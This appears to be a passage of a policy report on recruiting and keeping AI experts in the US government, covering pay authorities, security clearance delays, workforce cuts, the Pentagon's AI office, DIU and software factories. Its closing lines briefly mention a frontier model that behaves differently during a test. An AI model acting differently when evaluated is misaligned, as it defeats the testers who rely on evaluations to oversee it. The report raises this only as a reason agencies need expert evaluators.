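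Critical position pay has the highest ceiling of these options. Congress created it in 1990 for jobs that require an extremely high level of expertise and are critical to an important mission. OPM can authorize it for up to 800 positions at once, but in 2024 only 60 positions across 15 agencies were authorized, and only 10 people were receiving it, according to OPM's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). No agency had asked to exceed the top Executive Schedule rate, now $253,100, since OPM wrote the rules in 2008. OPM attributed the low use partly to extra layers of approval and vague criteria. Agencies also have to fund the pay from their own budgets, which may have discouraged some of them.

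In August 2026 OPM removed some of these obstacles. Agencies can now request pay of up to $253,100 without proving "exceptional circumstances", and OPM's director can approve higher rates without asking the president each time (Kupor 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). For those higher rates, an agency must still provide market pay data and evidence that it has had trouble recruiting. The agency can later reduce the extra pay if it decides the job no longer needs it, and an employee who knew this in advance cannot appeal.

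The first people paid more than $253,100 will mostly work on investment deals. In May 2026 President Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 positions in national security investment programs. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) describes plans to recruit investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals to work on critical minerals and other supply chains. Arrangements for company leave and deferred pay will follow those used by Tech Force. The 400 positions count toward the limit of 800, so if agencies fill them all, 400 will remain for all other experts.

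| Pay route | Highest salary in 2026 | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Most white-collar staff |
| Senior Executive Service | $228,000 | Senior managers |
| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more with OPM's approval | Exceptional experts; 10 people received it in 2024 |
| Critical position pay for national security investment | $400,000 | Up to 400 positions |

### From the job posting to the first secret document

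To hire someone, an agency writes a job description, finds money for the post and advertises it. Human resources staff screen the applications, managers interview the best candidates, and the agency makes an offer that depends on a background check. In ARI's story, Maya hears nothing for more than five weeks and takes the company job. A real hire takes much longer to complete. Even the faster routes take three to six months, according to LawAI.

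Part of the delay comes from a lack of recruiters. A Pentagon advisory board found that none of the department's 650 occupations was devoted to recruiting, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon advisory board urges competitive pay for civilian workforce* (2023). Human resources staff did the recruiting alongside their other duties. Federal News Network's *DoD decades behind private sector in recruiting talent for civilian jobs* reports that private companies employ some people just to look for candidates and others just to schedule interviews. LawAI adds that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI specialist.

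The clearance process has three phases. First, the agency collects the candidate's security questionnaire and fingerprints. Investigators then check records and interview people who know the candidate. Finally, officials decide whether the candidate is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the government's investigations.

LawAI estimated in November 2025 that TS/SCI clearance can take from six months to over a year. Top Secret cases averaged 205 days in the last quarter of 2025, near the lower end of that range. The average fell to 148 days in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, has a target of 75 days but expected the average to stay about the same in the following quarter.

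The official average leaves out the slowest 10% of cases. The council has started to count every case, but so far only for the investigation phase. In the spring, that phase averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret-level cases and 82 days for all of them. This implies that the slowest 10% averaged about 217 days, more than three times as long as the rest. An AI researcher who has lived in several countries and has relatives abroad is more likely than most people to be in that group.

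Contractors' employees wait longer, an average of 243 days for Top Secret cases, with 20 for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances. The 243-day average covers all cases, which explains part of the difference. The government-wide average also includes many new military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). The council's main report doesn't give a separate average for civilian employees, so five to eight months is a reasonable guess for an AI expert with an uncomplicated background.

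There is some reason to doubt these numbers. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness statistics it analyzed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. The sample covered seven agencies in one quarter of 2024, but one calculation error affected 95% of the clearances completed across the government. Much of the data from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials told GAO they had since corrected the method, so the 2026 averages should be more accurate.

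According to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, none of the published averages covers the separate decision to grant access to SCI. Some jobs also require a polygraph, and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the causes of long waits. Waits could lengthen again, because DCSA's pending cases rose from about 100,000 at the start of 2026 to either 121,000 (according to the council's main report) or 152,000 (according to its supplement) by the summer.

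About 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. An agency can let them start after a preliminary decision, which it bases on a quick check of the most useful records. For jobs at the Top Secret level, that decision took an average of 24 days in the spring of 2026. It isn't a Top Secret clearance, but some people also get temporary access to classified information if the early checks find nothing worrying.

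Suppose an AI researcher joins an agency for two years without temporary access to classified information. If the clearance arrives six months after the first day, 18 months remain for classified work, and if it takes 12 months, half the term remains. On a one-year term, the same delays would leave six months or nothing. The researcher can test public models or write unclassified software in the meantime, so the agency doesn't lose all that time. But someone hired to test whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon would have to put off the most important part of the job.

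The agency can recover some of this time by starting the clearance process when it makes the offer. If the researcher starts work three months later, a six-month clearance takes up only three months of the term. Hiring someone who already has a clearance avoids nearly all the delay, since transferring a clearance within the Department of Defense takes about two days. This is a strong practical reason to train people already in service or recruit from contractors.

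### Citizenship, past drug use and foreign ties

Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in America, according to LawAI. An agency could still learn from noncitizens by working with universities or companies on unclassified research, but those experts couldn't join its classified work.

Agencies have more room to relax their standards on past drug use. LawAI thinks the current standards may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. It recommends looking back over a shorter period, or granting more waivers to experts who pose little risk. This seems sensible for someone who stopped using drugs several years ago and is honest about it. Agencies would also have to publicize the change, since waivers would help less if candidates never applied.

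Investigators also ask about relatives, friends, property and business interests abroad, because a foreign government could use them to pressure an employee. These ties don't automatically disqualify a citizen, but they give investigators more to check. The government has good reason to be careful, since information about how frontier models perform on secret tests would be valuable to a rival. Hiring more investigators would be a better way to speed up these checks than relaxing them, which would be riskier than relaxing the drug rules.

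### The workforce cuts of 2025 and 2026

While agencies were trying to recruit AI experts, the government was cutting its workforce. In early 2025 the Trump administration offered most civilian employees several months of paid leave if they agreed to resign, and dismissed many employees still on probation. These measures contributed to the Pentagon's 11% loss of civilian staff. The cuts mostly did not target people who lacked technical skills, and engineers with good job prospects in industry could more easily accept the resignation offer than colleagues without such prospects.

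Recent recruits were especially vulnerable to job cuts because they were more likely to be on probation. It isn't clear how many of the people hired in the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge lost their jobs. The total number of AI specialists who left is also unknown, since the Pentagon had not finished marking its AI jobs in its personnel records. The clearest evidence of damage comes from particular offices, such as the Pentagon's depleted weapons-testing office.

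The cuts probably also made recruiting harder. A permanent government job used to offer security in return for lower pay, and a researcher who has watched new employees lose their jobs will reasonably value that security less. LawAI concluded that, because of the effort to shrink the workforce, the government was unlikely to hire AI security experts permanently in the foreseeable future.

### Which barrier matters most

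The Pentagon was losing technical staff long before these cuts. *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023) used LinkedIn data to track people in computer and mathematical occupations from 1998 to 2021. More than 75% of the moves into or out of the department were departures, while arrivals and departures were roughly equal in most other sectors. About 20% of the department's technology workers had degrees from highly ranked universities, compared with more than 60% at the largest technology companies. People in secret jobs may not describe them on LinkedIn, so the data could miss some of the department's best staff.

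The study doesn't establish that people left for money. It also found that technical workers stay longer in defense jobs than elsewhere, which suggests that many who join like something about the work. In Government Executive (2024), a technologist formerly at Microsoft and Amazon said she joined the government because she wanted a career "optimized for impact". Her example shows only that some people will leave well-paid jobs for public work, but an agency that needs a few dozen researchers doesn't have to persuade everyone.

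The work itself can drive technical experts away. Brookings interviewed current and former federal technologists in eight agencies and found that a risk-averse culture was slowing the adoption of AI. An engineer who joined to have an impact may leave if colleagues are afraid to use what she builds. This fits NSCAI's view that pay is a lesser obstacle than the work and the tools. Location matters too. James Ryseff argued in War on the Rocks in 2020 that the Pentagon should move more of its software jobs to the cities where the best engineers live, and accept that many will not stay for a whole career.

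Slow, poorly run hiring is probably a bigger obstacle to recruiting engineers than pay. Tech Force offers them competitive salaries but has fallen behind its recruitment plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* (2025) argues that the hiring process deters qualified people. It proposes better tests of candidates' skills and simpler hiring authorities.

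Candidates who give up could provide better evidence. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified people have decided against government work because of the vetting process, but it has no figures on how many. It plans to start a survey in December 2027 that asks people about their experience. Agencies could get an answer sooner by asking everyone who turns down an offer whether the reason was the salary, the delay or the job.

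Pay is a more serious barrier for people who have trained frontier models, but the government could afford to pay a small group of them more. Fifty researchers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year in salaries, about a third of the budget that Egan and colleagues proposed for CAISI. They would take up 50 of the 400 critical positions that the investment programs leave free. OPM would have to approve the salaries, and the researchers would have to be citizens who could get a clearance and were willing to give up or set aside their company shares. Those conditions may exclude more of the best candidates than a salary of $400,000 would.

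## What the Pentagon's AI office shows

Agencies also have to keep the experts they recruit, which the Pentagon's central AI office has struggled to do. Since 2018 the department has created the office, merged it with three others, moved it down the hierarchy and renamed it. A chief AI officer, a senior official in charge of an agency's use of AI, has led the office since 2022.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

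The Defense Department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to turn AI research into tools the military could use. The center began under the chief information officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). JAIC had to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and run large projects of its own on problems such as equipment maintenance and disaster relief. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general.

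Besides the training pilots, the JAIC left behind the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department merged the Foundation's main parts into Advana, a data analysis platform, and had stopped supporting the Foundation by September 2025, according to GAO. The CDAO told the auditors that other tools now meet the same need.

In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the JAIC to merge with the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer's organization and the office that ran Advana. She wanted one senior official to be responsible for data, AI and digital services. The merged office, the CDAO, was running by February 1, 2022, and reported directly to her. She later said this reporting line would produce an "empowered" office.

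The new office attracted senior people at first, hiring nearly a dozen leaders in 2022, including a chief technology officer, Bill Streilein, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. His directorate alone received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. The Congressional Research Service's history gives no staff or budget totals for any stage, so it is hard to tell how much expertise the office built before people began to leave.

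The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, but its responsibilities remained unclear. Its charter was due by June 2022 and was still in draft two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). Officials blamed the delay on the number of organizations that had to agree and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. Staff from both the CDAO and the chief information officer's office told the inspectors that the missing policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role.

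The CDAO finished other work in those years, including a toolkit for responsible AI, a department-wide AI strategy and a common glossary. It issued the charter in November 2024. GAO is still waiting for a companion document that sets out what the military services and other organizations must do. In August 2026, officials expected to finish it by April 2027.

The office has also changed heads often:

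| Head of the office | Background | In post | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Martell | Technology executive | 2022 to early 2024 | Deputy secretary |
| Radha Plumb | Defense acquisition expert | April 2024 to January 2025 | Deputy secretary |
| Margie Palmieri (acting) | The office's deputy head | Early 2025 | Deputy secretary |
| Douglas Matty | Former Army officer who had led its AI task force | April to December 2025 | Deputy secretary, then under secretary for research and engineering |
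| Andrew Mapes (acting) | The office's deputy head | December 2025 to January 2026 | Under secretary |
| Cameron Stanley | Air Force veteran, most recently at Amazon Web Services | Since January 2026 | Under secretary |

Only Martell has stayed more than a year, although Stanley may soon do the same. An engineer who joined in 2022 for a two-year project could easily have finished it under a new boss with different priorities.

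### The departures of 2025

Many of the office's leaders left within a few months. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*, from May 2025, reports the departures of Garrett Berntsen, the deputy for mission analytics; Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisitions; Jock Padgett, who worked on command and control; and Matt Strohmeyer, who ran a series of military experiments. Jennifer Hay, the director of the Defense Digital Service, left with her team. One official called the organization "clearly in crisis". A defense official replied that the departures showed the quality of the people the office had employed.

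The losses continued through the year. The office abolished the chief technology officer's post and directorate, and Streilein is now back at Lincoln Laboratory. A CDAO official said abolishing them would have little effect because every other directorate had its own technical staff. Palmieri, the office's deputy head since 2022, left in August, a department spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk.

Defense One reported in August 2025 that the CDAO had lost two top architects and nearly 60% of its workers. The figure appears in a passage about modernizing Advana, so it may describe that project's team and not the whole office. Either way, it suggests the cuts reached the people who built and maintained systems. Most of the leaders who left were managers, so the office lost knowledge of the department and its suppliers, but probably little research-level understanding of frontier models.

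Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the office that August, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) that the CDAO had had "some great engineers", but that many good people left because it was not producing usable tools. Michael had joined the department on May 20, after many of the departures, and said he knew the earlier history from outside. Officials who were there in May attributed the departures to both the administration's workforce cuts and individual decisions to leave. Leaders were reportedly considering a merger with another organization at the time.

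These explanations may all be partly right, but the remedies differ. A faster office should keep more engineers if they left because they could not get anything into use, but a few years of stability will help more than speed if they left because of resignation offers and an uncertain future. Michael described rebuilding as "really hard right now" because people with advanced AI skills can earn so much in industry.

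### Two views of the 2025 move

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO from his direct supervision to Michael's. He wrote in a memo that the move would bring AI strategy, development and use under one official, connect research more closely to operations, and make clear who would look after and pay for the department's AI platforms. In a statement, the office promised faster adoption of commercial AI (CDAO, 2025).

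The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Shanahan, by then retired, thought that, whatever the intention, the armed forces would conclude that AI was not a priority. Senior officials had reportedly raised a similar concern about the Defense Innovation Unit, saying it lost influence when it reported to the same under secretary. Congress later ordered that the unit's director report directly to the secretary.

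The office's leaders disagree. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Mapes argues that the move made AI more prominent and gave staff more time to deliver tools, partly because the CDAO no longer needs its own business office. The GenAI.mil platform opened four months after the move, and the January 2026 strategy then made it one of seven "pace-setting projects" assigned to the CDAO. Others included Swarm Forge, on teamwork between people and machines, and Ender's Foundry, on simulation and testing. The office also split Advana, now called the War Data Platform, into three programs because the platform had accumulated too many purposes and tools.

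GenAI.mil is decent evidence that the office could deliver something quickly after the move. It's weaker evidence of expertise, since the first version gave staff a model that Google had built. It also doesn't show that the new reporting line sped up the work, because the department's leaders wanted commercial AI in use quickly and might have got it just as fast if the CDAO hadn't moved.

The critics cannot blame the move for the departures that DefenseScoop reported in May, three months earlier. Their concern about influence is more persuasive. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) describes a GAO report that found Michael has little guarantee that research the services fund themselves will match his priorities. If he has trouble directing that research, an office one level below him may find it even harder. But the CDAO had unclear authority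 and lost many of its leaders while it reported to the deputy secretary, so moving it back probably wouldn't be enough.

The latest change was mostly to the office's name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports the department's assurance that existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

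It has since become harder to find out who works there. An organization chart from February 2025, CDAO (2025), shows a chief technology officer, a team for managing digital talent and a director for an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026), reports that by late November 2026 the leadership page of the office's website listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Maven Smart System's program director had left that job and that several other senior posts were empty. The department would not confirm who ran the program. One unnamed source is weak evidence of another exodus, but not knowing who is in charge is already a problem for military users and suppliers who need to know whom to contact.

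### Seven empty posts in the responsible AI team

GAO's audit of October 14, 2026, looked more closely at the office's Responsible AI Division. Responsible AI is the department's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy enough that people will use them. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and defense agencies carry it out. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was supposed to speed up adoption by rigorously assessing, testing and monitoring AI systems and by removing unnecessary policy barriers.

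A 2023 memo authorized 10 posts for this team, including one for an AI ethicist, but the team had filled only three by February 2026. By then, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the real number was higher, so three people could not have examined more than a small share of them closely.

The department's plan for responsible AI is also behind, with 29 of its 64 lines of work incomplete as of April 2026, according to the audit findings reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. A council that brings together people working on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that working together would have helped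 with.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. But CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring. Neither recommendation has a completion date, and GAO lists both as open.

The office may have vacancies because it couldn't find suitable people, or because it didn't try very hard, since the January 2026 strategy put speed first and redefined responsible AI to favor models without restrictions on lawful military use. The officials' forecast fits the second explanation better. If so, higher salaries or faster clearances would make little difference until the department's leaders wanted the posts filled.

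GAO also asked 10 military services, agencies and commands about one AI system each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said its suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. Ten systems are too few to represent the department, and the survey cannot show whether a full team would have prevented these problems, though the team existed to help with problems of this kind.

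### Fewer people to check AI weapons

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is separate from the SIO. The office oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year.

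Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarizes GAO's report on the cuts, adds that the number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing, and the department had canceled or merged others. The office still went from about two programs per civilian post to almost four, with less help from contractors.

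Staff told GAO of a specific gap in expertise in electronic warfare, not AI, and GAO found no case in which a faulty weapon had reached troops as a result. Still, the office closed the directorate whose work included emerging technologies while building up new units for cyber and space. Others in the office may have taken over the AI work, but with so few people, the office could easily lose it.

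AI-enabled weapons are hard to test. A drone that recognizes targets well in a desert may do badly in a snow-covered town, and each software update can change its behavior. Testers have to know which conditions are likely to cause mistakes and test again after important updates. A specialist in another kind of weapon could learn to do this, but probably not while taking on twice as many programs.

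The office may also miss some of these weapons. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster Pentagon route for developing new equipment. The office's staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests that the law requires. AI products change quickly, so their developers have more reason than most to want such a route.

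The cuts also reduced the testers' standing. The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, but lower-ranking staff took over their roles. An engineer who finds a serious flaw in an AI system still has to persuade a powerful program manager to delay the system, and is now less likely to have a senior official's support.

### Chief AI officers in other agencies

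Civilian agencies have had to appoint chief AI officers since 2024, but there seems to be no public study of whether these officials built up more expertise than the CDAO did. The available figures mostly measure AI use. GAO found that reported AI uses across 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Much of that growth probably came from better commercial products, such as chatbots, which an agency can buy without hiring anyone who understands them.

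Civilian agencies showed little sign of doing better than Defense. They had the same trouble reaching technical experts when they bought AI, and Defense had a central AI office for years before civilian agencies had to name chief AI officers.

Those officers have also worked in shrinking agencies. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that all 22 agencies that gave GAO figures had fewer staff at the start of 2026 than at the end of 2024. About 378,000 people left during 2025, and the agencies hired 127,000. These totals cover every occupation, but a chief AI officer who wanted to build a technical team that year would probably have had to compete for posts with the rest of the agency.

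## Whether innovation units and software factories keep technical people

A small unit with its own hiring and buying rules might escape some of that competition for posts. Its leaders can look for a particular kind of engineer and let people get their work into use before they lose patience. The Defense Department has tried this with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from companies, and with "software factories", where troops and civilians write software for the military.

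The rest of the department sets a low standard for keeping technical people. Leaders of major Air Force programs described a "substantial" loss of talent in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*. One thought government offers to leave early had added to a wave of normal retirements. There seem to be no public retention figures for DIU or the factories, so the evidence comes mostly from what their leaders and former members say, and from what became of the units.

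### The Defense Innovation Unit

Ash Carter, then defense secretary, founded DIU in April 2015 and based it in Mountain View, California, to introduce the Pentagon to technology companies that had never worked with it. A year later the unit also began running purchases. Most of its staff have experience both in defense, often in uniform, and in the technology industry, a combination DIU calls "dual fluency". Doug Beck, its director until August 2025, was a former Apple executive and a Navy reservist. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025), he called these people the unit's "secret sauce" and credited Congress with giving DIU wider powers to hire them from the private sector.

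GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes how DIU buys. Its staff first ask a military customer what problem it has and check that companies already sell something that might solve it. They publish a short problem statement, and companies have about 10 days to respond, usually in no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU and the customer invite the most promising companies to pitch, ask the best of those for full proposals, and negotiate agreements to build prototypes. The steps after the first responses should take 60 to 90 days, and the prototype another 12 to 24 months. If the prototype works, the military can give the company a production contract without holding a second competition.

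Working through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) suits a customer who doesn't know enough to write detailed requirements. In one project, the Air Force and other partners wanted to use commercial data to spot interference with GPS. DIU's staff found several data analysis firms that could do it, many of them new to government work. One partner told GAO that the AI market had changed so much that, without DIU, the partner would have struggled to choose a supplier. By November 2024, three of the project's four prototypes were supporting military operations. This is good evidence that one office of informed buyers can serve customers who have no such buyers themselves.

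Between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, 85% of the agreements missed the 90-day goal, taking about 172 days on average. That is still much faster than the two years that Department of Veterans Affairs officials said an ordinary contract takes.

It is harder to say how many prototypes lasted. DIU signed 450 prototype agreements in those years, and 62 of them, or 14%, led to production contracts. That percentage understates the success rate, because some prototypes were unfinished and several companies often built competing versions for the same customer. DIU reported a success rate of 51%, but it counted only projects with at least one finished prototype. By May 2025 the total had reached 531 agreements, and Beck put the success rate at 56%.

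A production contract can also be small or short, so a stricter test is whether the product joins a program of record, an established program that the service plans and budgets for over several years. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU FY22 Transitions* (2023) counted 52 products that had won follow-on contracts since 2016, and 16 of them had joined such a program. That is hard to compare with the department's usual record because, according to Lyskawa's *GAO Says DOD Lacks Crucial Info On Prototype Deals* (2025), the Pentagon does not track whether its prototype agreements lead to standard production contracts.

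Some of the failures were due to funding. DIU's military partners paid more than 90% of the cost of the prototypes, so a product could work well and still stall because the partner had no long-term budget for it. GAO also found several organizations with missions similar to DIU's, such as the Air Force's AFWERX and the Navy's NavalX. In December 2023, DIU formed a group to coordinate them, but the group had not decided how to measure its success. DIU also had not set measurable goals for its new strategy.

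### DIU in 2026

DIU has gained funding and a more permanent status, while its leaders have changed rapidly. Its funding rose from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million the next year, and was still about $1 billion in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth made it a "field activity", a status for organizations that serve several parts of the military. Its director reports to Hegseth, although West told Congress in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026) that the unit follows the strategic direction of Emil Michael, the under secretary.

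Four people have run DIU since the summer of 2025. Beck resigned that August under political pressure, according to Pentagon sources quoted in Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* (2025), and Michael filled in. Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, took over in March 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* that West took leave in October to help create a military command for drones and that his deputy, the venture capital investor Travis Metz, became acting director.

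Before he left, West reduced the unit's seven technology teams to three. They cover drones and autonomous warfare, the networks that connect sensors to weapons, and technologies that promise very large gains in price, speed or capability. AI used to have its own team, but West expected every team to use it and said special AI projects would continue. This could spread knowledge of AI through the unit, but a military customer with a hard question about a frontier model may find it harder to know whom to ask.

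DIU has at least made itself less dependent on keeping particular people. The Defense Department now uses DIU's contracting method by default to buy software, and buyers from other offices come to DIU to learn the method on real purchases, then take that experience back to their own offices.

### Kessel Run

In a software factory, coders work beside the people who will use their program. They release a simple version early, watch what goes wrong, and improve it in cycles that usually last one to four weeks. The same team handles security and keeps the program running.

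The Air Force's Kessel Run began in Boston in 2017. Nobody wore a uniform, partly because the shared office was not secure and partly so that people would argue about ideas without worrying about rank. Ken Kato, one of its first members, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots ‘Back to the Future’* that Kessel Run could deliver in three months what might take other defense organizations three years.

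Kessel Run's best-known success is Slapshot, an app for planning flights. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the unit rapidly expanded the app to support an evacuation of more than 123,000 people. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, cites this as proof that it delivered when it mattered most. The figure covers the whole evacuation, though, and it is unclear how many fewer people would have got out with older planning tools.

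Kessel Run trained its airmen by pairing them with experienced contract programmers. Bryon Kroger, one of its founders, says most airmen came for only six months, so the unit replaced half its staff twice a year. Those who came for three years usually went on to jobs unrelated to software, and the unit's leaders changed every two years. Kroger now runs a company that writes military software, and Beachkofski became chief technology officer of a sports data company. Kato stayed in defense work and started the Navy's software factory. Three careers are too few to represent the whole staff, but Kroger's account suggests that Kessel Run attracted good people more easily than it kept them.

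Beachkofski says that by 2022 cuts to the training budget had forced changes he didn't want, and Kroger says the unit was failing at its mission by then. In March 2025 the unit's next leader, Colonel Richard Lopez, announced that companies would write the code while government engineers managed them. A single company would be responsible for each group of products, replacing mixed teams of government coders and hourly contractors. Lopez said this would make the companies more accountable, and that his engineers would still work with them every day.

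An anonymous engineer who had been there since 2019 called the plan a return to the methods that had given the military bad software for decades. Kroger agreed with Lopez, and his view is more persuasive because he had helped build the model that Lopez was replacing. He argued that the Air Force could not wait ten years to train programmers with ten years' experience. He would still let airmen spend six months building an app beside a contractor, then send them to a purchasing office, where they could write better contracts and stand up to suppliers. The engineer doubted this would be easy, because very few people know how to describe this style of work in a government contract.

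Kessel Run continues as a buyer of systems. In June 2026, Lopez handed it over to Colonel Brian Viola, who has degrees in computer and electrical engineering. *Delivering combat advantage*, Blumenstein's Air Force notice of the change, says the division "architects and acquires" its systems.

### The Army Software Factory

The Army intended soldiers to write the software at its factory, though the software company VMware helped set it up (ExecutiveGov, 2021) and other firms sent mentors. The factory opened at Austin Community College in Texas in April 2021 with a first group of 25, and its leaders planned for 180 people on site, according to Community Impact's *From a rifle to a keyboard* (2021). Members serve three years, including six months of training, so they have far longer to become useful than most of Kessel Run's airmen had.

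In January 2026 the Army signed a 10-year, $16 million agreement with Austin Community College, following a five-year pilot that cost $8 million. Both agreements come to $1.6 million a year, although the college's *ACC, U.S. Army Deepen Landmark Partnership to Redefine Military Technical Training* (2026) presents the new one as an expansion. The college teaches software development and design, and when soldiers needed to learn soldering in late 2025, its teachers adapted a course within weeks.

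The factory's director, Colonel Vito Errico, says it has saved "hundreds of millions of dollars". If that is roughly right, the factory has saved much more than it cost, even counting the soldiers' salaries. But he gave no breakdown by product, and there seems to be no independent estimate of what any of its apps saved.

Errico was a major and the factory's co-director in 2021, so leading this work did not stop him from being promoted twice. His case is encouraging for officers who want to run software teams, but it is weaker evidence about those who want to keep coding. The factory also gives leadership jobs to people from outside software. *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory* (Fath, 2026) describes a lieutenant colonel with no technical background who leads six teams and translates between developers and senior officers.

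The first group's three years ended around the start of 2024, but there are no public figures on how many of those soldiers went on to other software jobs, returned to their old specialties or left the Army. Some future graduates could move into the Army's new AI specialty for officers, but enlisted coders would need a separate career path.

### Cuts, mergers and survivors

The Defense Digital Service, already part of the CDAO, was the clearest closure of 2025. Nearly all of its 14 staff resigned after the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, left them out of its reforms, according to Politico reporting carried by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Kessel Run kept its name but lost most of its coding work. The Army's software factory secured another decade with its partner college, where the Marine Corps has set up a factory modeled on it.

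The fate of many smaller factories is unclear. The Air Force had 17 software factories and three software engineering groups in August 2022, and was already considering reorganizing them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF software factories*. No public list shows which of the 17 still write their own software, and no auditor appears to have compared their costs or how often they duplicated work.

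### What AI coding agents change

In June 2026 about 30 Kessel Run staff, some with little or no experience of AI tools, took a two-day course on building apps with AI. Blumenstein, in *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery*, quotes an instructor who said that each team was building an app that would have taken four to six months two or three years earlier, and that one person could now do every job on a team. The organizers had set up the computing environment and provided coaches, so an airman working alone would probably take longer. Even so, a six-month posting is now long enough to build something useful, which removes much of Kroger's old objection to using short-term coders.

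The course also helps Kessel Run as a buyer, because staff who have built even one app with an AI agent are harder to overcharge. Deputy chief Jennifer McBee said that when a company asks for four months to do a job, her staff may now know that they could do it in a day.

The same tools weaken the case for a separate factory. If a logistics planner can describe a problem to an agent and have a working app by the afternoon, a programmer may be most useful working beside the planner. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, tried something like this during the Iran war. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts worked with the command's operators and prototyped dozens of apps.

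But dozens of apps need dozens of security approvals, and someone has to maintain each app after its author leaves. West told Congress that commercial products often get stuck waiting for approval to run on military networks, for access to classified systems or for a chance to be tested. AI agents can write code and check much of it, but an official still has to accept the risk. A smaller factory of experienced engineers who approve, secure and maintain other people's apps would probably be more useful than a large one full of beginners.

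### Building apps and judging models

An excellent app builder may know little about the frontier model inside the app. The builder sends the model a request, checks the answer and asks users whether the tool helps. This work takes engineering skill, but not the research-level understanding needed to tell, for example, whether the model behaves differently during a test.

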